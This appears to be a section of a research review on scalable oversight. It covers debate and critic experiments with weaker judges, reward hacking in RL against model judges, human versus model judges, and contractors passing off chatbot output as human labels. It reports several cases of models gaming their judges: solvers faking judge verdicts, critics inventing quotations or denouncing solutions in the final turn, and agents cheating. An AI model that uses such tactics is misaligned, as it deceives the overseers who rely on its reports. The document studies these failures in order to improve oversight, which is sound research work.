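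*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that model-written critiques also help people find flaws in model-written code, although the critic models sometimes invented problems. The same year, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text the judge could not see, and debate worked better than consultancy. This advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so some of it must come from debaters quoting useful passages, which is easier than helping a judge evaluate something already in view.

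Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge answers to tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding, with all the material in view. Debate improved on consultancy by less than it had in the hidden-text experiments. Many of these comparisons made consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the researchers told the consultant to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

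In 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They used four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code, and rated the players with Elo scores. At a given gap in ratings, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen model got stronger. This is a reason to have each generation of models judge the next rather than rely on one weak judge for every later system.

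### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues ran experiments on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, with no information hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and its defence. The researchers let the models choose their positions, so no consultant had to defend an answer it would have rejected.

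The researchers scored the judge by averaging its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. For the correct verdicts they reviewed, the last two columns of the table show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
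| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. When the judge was given a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which is the safer estimate.

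Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge gained nearly all of the critic's advantage. The judge's rate of accepting incorrect solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy. This error does the most harm in training because it rewards the policy for bad work.

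Every strong model in the study, including those in the two failed pairings, was better at checking solutions than at producing them. For critique to help the judge, the critic therefore needs knowledge that the judge lacks, even when checking is easier than solving.

With only five pairings, this is a well-supported hypothesis rather than a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the requirement as a minimum level of judge ability in *When does debate help a weak judge*, an updated account that adds a mathematics test. The programming results also fit this description, since the judge that benefited could solve 65 percent of the problems by itself, compared with 59 and 52 percent for the two that didn't. But the puzzle judges benefited although they could solve only 13 and 29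 percent of the puzzles, so the minimum can't be a fixed success rate across tasks.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first message. A developer who only needs a better label could therefore use a single critique. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the gains of debate, so those gains did not come simply from giving the judge more text.

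### Training against a judge with a critic in the room

Elasky and colleagues tested fixed models. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing and looks for whatever the judge will accept. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported the first good evidence that debate can hold this back. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. Each step of debate training worked as follows:

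1. The model writes a solution. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the critic and the judge.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

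The baseline left out the critic, so the judge saw only the solution. A third version used the known answers as a verifiable reward, to show how well the model could do with perfect labels.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the known answers. Debate recovered about 45 percent of the performance gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). This estimate is rough because it depends on a difference of about two points and on a single training run with the known answers. The researchers note that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their figures look more certain than they are.

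The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues tracked this by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.80 and the correlation is 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.96 and the correlation falls to 0.24, although still only 75 solutions are right. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily without a critic. Adding a critic kept it stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer.

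In the transcripts, the solver trained without a critic inserted comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own verdict or an opponent's remarks. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

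Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in reward hacking may have come from slower training. In preliminary tests, however, a critic that did not train along with the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone, which suggests that the critic needed to be able to adapt.

### The critic's own reward hacking

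The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a length limit, the judge favoured long texts, so the critic wrote longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

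Even under these limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still depended on rejection, and after training it behaved the same way as a critic without that instruction. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a case whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the solver improves. Only the solver's first answer is used after training.

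In a further test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy close to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that judges able to check a critique gain little from further rounds.

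The researchers also tested whether the critic could have done better. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when they rewarded it directly for this, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the critic could recognise right answers but had trouble getting the judge to accept them. This may help explain why debate stopped short of the accuracy that the known answers made possible.

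Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic's exploitation got worse during training. In that experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated mathematics problems before a much smaller Llama judge. The solver's accuracy rose and ended higher than it did without a critic. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

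Accuracy can improve under such a judge because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, and training makes them more likely. But the judge's verdicts would be nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is correct.

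Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to how hard the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so the other team limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also capped the critic's length more tightly than the other team did, which they consider essential with current models.

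### People and models as judges of the same debates

Both training experiments used a model as the judge, but the original proposal was meant for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models as judges on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a false general belief about the subject. The models in the table were given no such beliefs.

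| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a separate group, people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

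The result for people is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, and the percentages for the main debate condition are consistent with 92 people giving 38 right answers at first and 53 after the debate. With so few people, the final 57.6 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is not clearly better than chance. Guessing the second time would have brought the average to 50 percent, which could account for about half of the rise. The consultancy group started at 51 percent, so guessing would not have raised its average.

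When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of groups of judges after the debate, weighting each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. People who reported confidence of at least 75 on a scale of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall.

The comparison between people and models is uneven because most of the models were already accurate before the debate. A judge that starts at 93 percent cannot gain 16 points. The researchers therefore also told models to hold false beliefs. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. But a model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how it would treat its own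 mistakes.

Groups of model judges didn't solve the problem. Seven judges did no better than three, and when three copies of the same model discussed a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in groups of identical models, those with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one. In groups of seven judges drawn from five different models, those with the wrong answer switched more often, and discussion improved accuracy.

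### Why the results differ, and what mathematics leaves out

Much of the disagreement between these studies is probably because some judges had more to learn from the debaters than others. In the hidden-text experiments, every accurate quotation gave the judge new information. Carro and colleagues' human judges knew little about the subjects being debated, so they could learn a lot from Claude, but most of the model judges already knew nearly as much as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must know more than the judge would predict little gain for those models. Gemma had more to learn but still got worse, perhaps because it could not check the arguments.

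Tests of fixed models can't show how training changes a critic. An honest critique from a model that hasn't been trained as a critic may help a judge, but a critic trained for thousands of steps will find the judge's weaknesses, just as a solver does. Whether debate then helps depends on details such as word limits and who speaks last, which are hard to set correctly without known answers to show when accuracy is falling.

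Mathematics is convenient for research because it supplies such answers. It also suits debate unusually well in one respect, because a single false step can invalidate a proof. Advice on whether to operate on a patient may contain a minor mistake and still be the best available, so finding the mistake does not settle the question. A judge who has to weigh many uncertain considerations is also easier to sway with a confident tone.

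In another respect, the mathematics test was harder than it needed to be. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even when the critic found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. Having the judge assess the reasoning instead would be closer to the original idea.

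Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to move on to tasks without exact answers. For these, they suggest training small models with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known correct answers. Comparing the two judges would show when the debaters exploit a weakness of the small judge, but not when both judges share that weakness.

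## What people still supply in 2026

Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 workers had sorted ImageNet's photographs, closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers in July and announced the closure in late August. In a banner on the site, it said only that the decision followed "an assessment", and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes the lack of a specific reason. Customers of two other Amazon labelling services also lost access to Mechanical Turk's workers, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

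The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that the market for labelled data has grown, but that buyers now want experts instead of people who do small tasks for a few cents each. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, said that Mechanical Turk had been declining for years as workers moved to its competitors. Its closure therefore doesn't show that developers have stopped buying human labels.

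### Human labels that came from a model

By 2023, some of the work on Mechanical Turk already came from language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries from 44 people. The researchers had trained a classifier that distinguished ChatGPT's summaries from older human ones with 99 percent accuracy. It classed 21 of the new summaries (46 percent) as machine-written, and 15 (33 percent of the total) had an estimated probability of at least 98 percent.

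The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers pasted nothing into their summaries, and the classifier labeled all five summaries human-written. Most of the summaries it flagged as machine-written shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers had probably pasted in text from elsewhere.

The 46 percent figure comes from 44 people doing one task that chatbots do well, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 31 to 61 percent. News reports about the closure repeated the figure as if it described all of the platform's workers, but those who sorted photographs had less to gain from a chatbot in 2023.

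Better-paid contractors also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. Internal instructions forbid reviewers to use detection software because it is unreliable, so reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published an estimate of how many contractors go undetected.

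Recording a model's labels as human matters most when a developer uses those labels to test a model judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70 percent of comparisons, but contractors secretly copied 40 percent of the test labels from the same model. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same comparison, the measured agreement is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82 percent. Statistical corrections for a judge's errors fail in the same way, because they treat the supposedly human labels as correct.

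Contractors who consult the same chatbot make the same mistakes, so collecting several votes on each example removes few of them. A developer who keeps human data to protect against model collapse may actually be keeping model output.

Sabotage by a few people does less harm. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time, and 5 percent of labellers reverse their choices, labellers still choose A 86 percent of the time. A reward model would then score A 1.8 points above B instead of 2.2.

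### Professionals who write down what good work is

Training on people's ratings made chatbots sound intelligent but did not make them reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception because software tests could check the results. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for checking work in other fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge.

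One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined several hundred people writing requests that a chatbot's users might make. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later.

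Katya worked through Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment service for engineers. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported about $2 million a day and an average rate of $86 an hour, both from Mercor's website. The August total is about $133 per contractor per day, or only an hour and a half of work if the average rate is still $86.

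High advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn in a year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Yet Longreads, summarising Dzieza's interviews with dozens of workers, describes the work as low-paying and precarious. One screenwriter called it "the gig economy to the very extreme".

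Companies will pay for hours of rubric writing because they can reuse the criteria. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya answered, a four-hour task costs $180. If a model judge uses the rubric to score 10,000 answers, the human work costs 1.8 cents per answer.

### Learning from written comments

Another way to get more from an expert's time is to use the reasons for a judgment as well as the verdict. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies work that experts can judge, but too slowly to judge every output. A strong Claude model stood in for the human expert. In one experiment, it commented on 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the other, it commented on Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for first experiments in AI alignment projects.

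The reward model started as a copy of the small model. In the most successful version, training had four steps:

1. Have the expert write comments and a score for several thousand of the policy's outputs.
2. Fine-tune the reward model to write the same comments and scores.
3. Train the policy on the reward model's scores for a few hundred updates.
4. Collect comments on the policy's new outputs, update the reward model and return to step 3.

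The fourth step keeps the reward model from becoming outdated, which happened in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton also trained policies on the expert's own score for every output, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained policy and this result each method closed, and how many fewer expert judgments it needed.

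| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with basic instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with a rubric based on the comments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on the comments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap on stories too when the number of judgments was cut only to a third. The rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans. However, the expert model had written each rubric from about ten examples, so this result is weak evidence against rubrics that professionals spend hours writing.

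The comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained on comments alone worked as well as one trained on both. When Ye and Benton used only the scores, the policy began exploiting the reward model within 200 updates, even after they refreshed it. A score of 60 doesn't show whether a story lost points for plot or style, so the reward model has to infer the reason. But the scores-only model also produced its number without first writing an assessment, which may explain part of the difference.

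Ye and Benton measured success by the same expert model's scores, so their results show that the policies learned to get high scores from Claude, and human readers might disagree with those scores. They tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. The method still needs a lot of expert time. Even the smallest version began with 3,000 comments, which would cost $129,000 if a human expert earning $86 an hour spent half an hour on each.

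### Five levels of automation

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, according to what people must keep supplying while a model learns.

| Level | What is automated | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that sets the standard | Comparisons by contractors for RLHF | A judgment or answer for each example |
| L1 | Applying human criteria | Rubrics as Rewards | The criteria, and the tasks |
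| L2 | The source of the reward | Kimina-Prover, trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs | The theorems to prove, and the checker |
| L3 | Tasks and the settings for them | Agent World Model, which generates databases, tools, tasks and tests of success | Broad goals, limits and starting material |
| L4 | The whole loop | None yet | Intent, safety limits and independent audits |

A single model can use several levels. In ordinary RLHF, the comparisons are at L0 and the reward model trained on them is at L1. A program checks DeepSeek-R1's mathematics answers, but Yang and colleagues also place these checks at L0 because every new question needs its own known answer. Much of the work that Mercor sells helps developers move from L0 to L1.

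Higher levels require less human work, but they don't necessarily improve training, and each brings its own errors. At L3, the tasks a model writes may all be too easy or all be impossible. Absolute Zero discouraged this by rewarding the model for writing puzzles it could solve only sometimes. Another option is a reward of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This reward is highest for tasks solved half the time.

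No method has reached L4. Agent-World is among the closest. After each round of training, it finds the agent's weaknesses and generates new tasks to address them. When every part of the loop changes together, the parts can become consistent with one another and still be wrong. In SPELL, a system described by Yang and colleagues, the model that checks answers can learn from its own majority votes. When trained on those votes alone, it eventually marked every answer correct. SPELL limits this drift by comparing the checker's verdicts with fixed rules on questions where such rules exist.

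Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Reverse Supervision at Scale* that faster computers would not remove the need for some trusted starting point. Even a program that tried every possible set of labels for a collection of yes-or-no examples, and trained a model on each set, would need a few trusted examples to choose the best model. With 100 unlabelled examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to try, and each further example doubles the number. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only about 20 more examples in the same time.

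This argument rules out blind search but not every method without human labels. In Unsupervised Elicitation, a pretrained model guided the search for labels, although it couldn't infer that researchers wanted poems about the sun. For familiar ideas, people may need to supply few labels or none, but they still have to say what they want and need a way to check that they got it.

### Whether people should stay in the loop

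Yang and colleagues treat human judgment as a limit on progress. The records of an AI agent's work are becoming too long for people to read, and experts may need a model's help to find mistakes in tasks at the limit of their own ability. Tasks chosen by people also limit what a model can learn, because training can't correct a weakness that none of the tasks expose. A training loop that generated its own tasks and rewards could in principle take a model beyond what its supervisors know. Yang and colleagues still don't recommend automating everything, and they expect that stable training may still need occasional human audits.

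In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster want people to do much more than audit. They propose building AI systems designed to do AI research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Advances such as AlexNet and RLHF took researchers many failed attempts, and they argue that people and models working together should find the next advance sooner than full automation would, because the two currently have different strengths. They argue that collaboration should also be safer, because an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, while people who take part in each step have more chances to notice and change direction.

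Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. Anthropic's nine Claude agents are some evidence against the claim about speed, since they far outperformed two researchers who had worked on the same problem. But that problem had an automatic score, which most research lacks. The same experiment supports the claim about safety, because people found and disqualified the agents' cheating.

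The argument that human involvement speeds up research will weaken as models improve, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. The argument that it makes research safer doesn't require people to be as good at research as the models, but they do have to understand what they approve. If they can't follow an experiment, taking part in every step gives them little more control than an audit would.

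People would still set the system's values under either proposal. Laboratories already do this by writing principles for their models, and a few principles can have a large effect. In Constitutional AI, 16 principles guided more than 180,000 comparisons. Weston and Foerster suggest that people and models write such constitutions together and then test them. A model could find contradictions or cases that people missed. But if the same model helps write a principle, applies it in training and evaluates the result, one mistaken preference in the model could affect all three stages. To detect it, a laboratory would need people to judge the trained model's behaviour without copying their answers from a chatbot.
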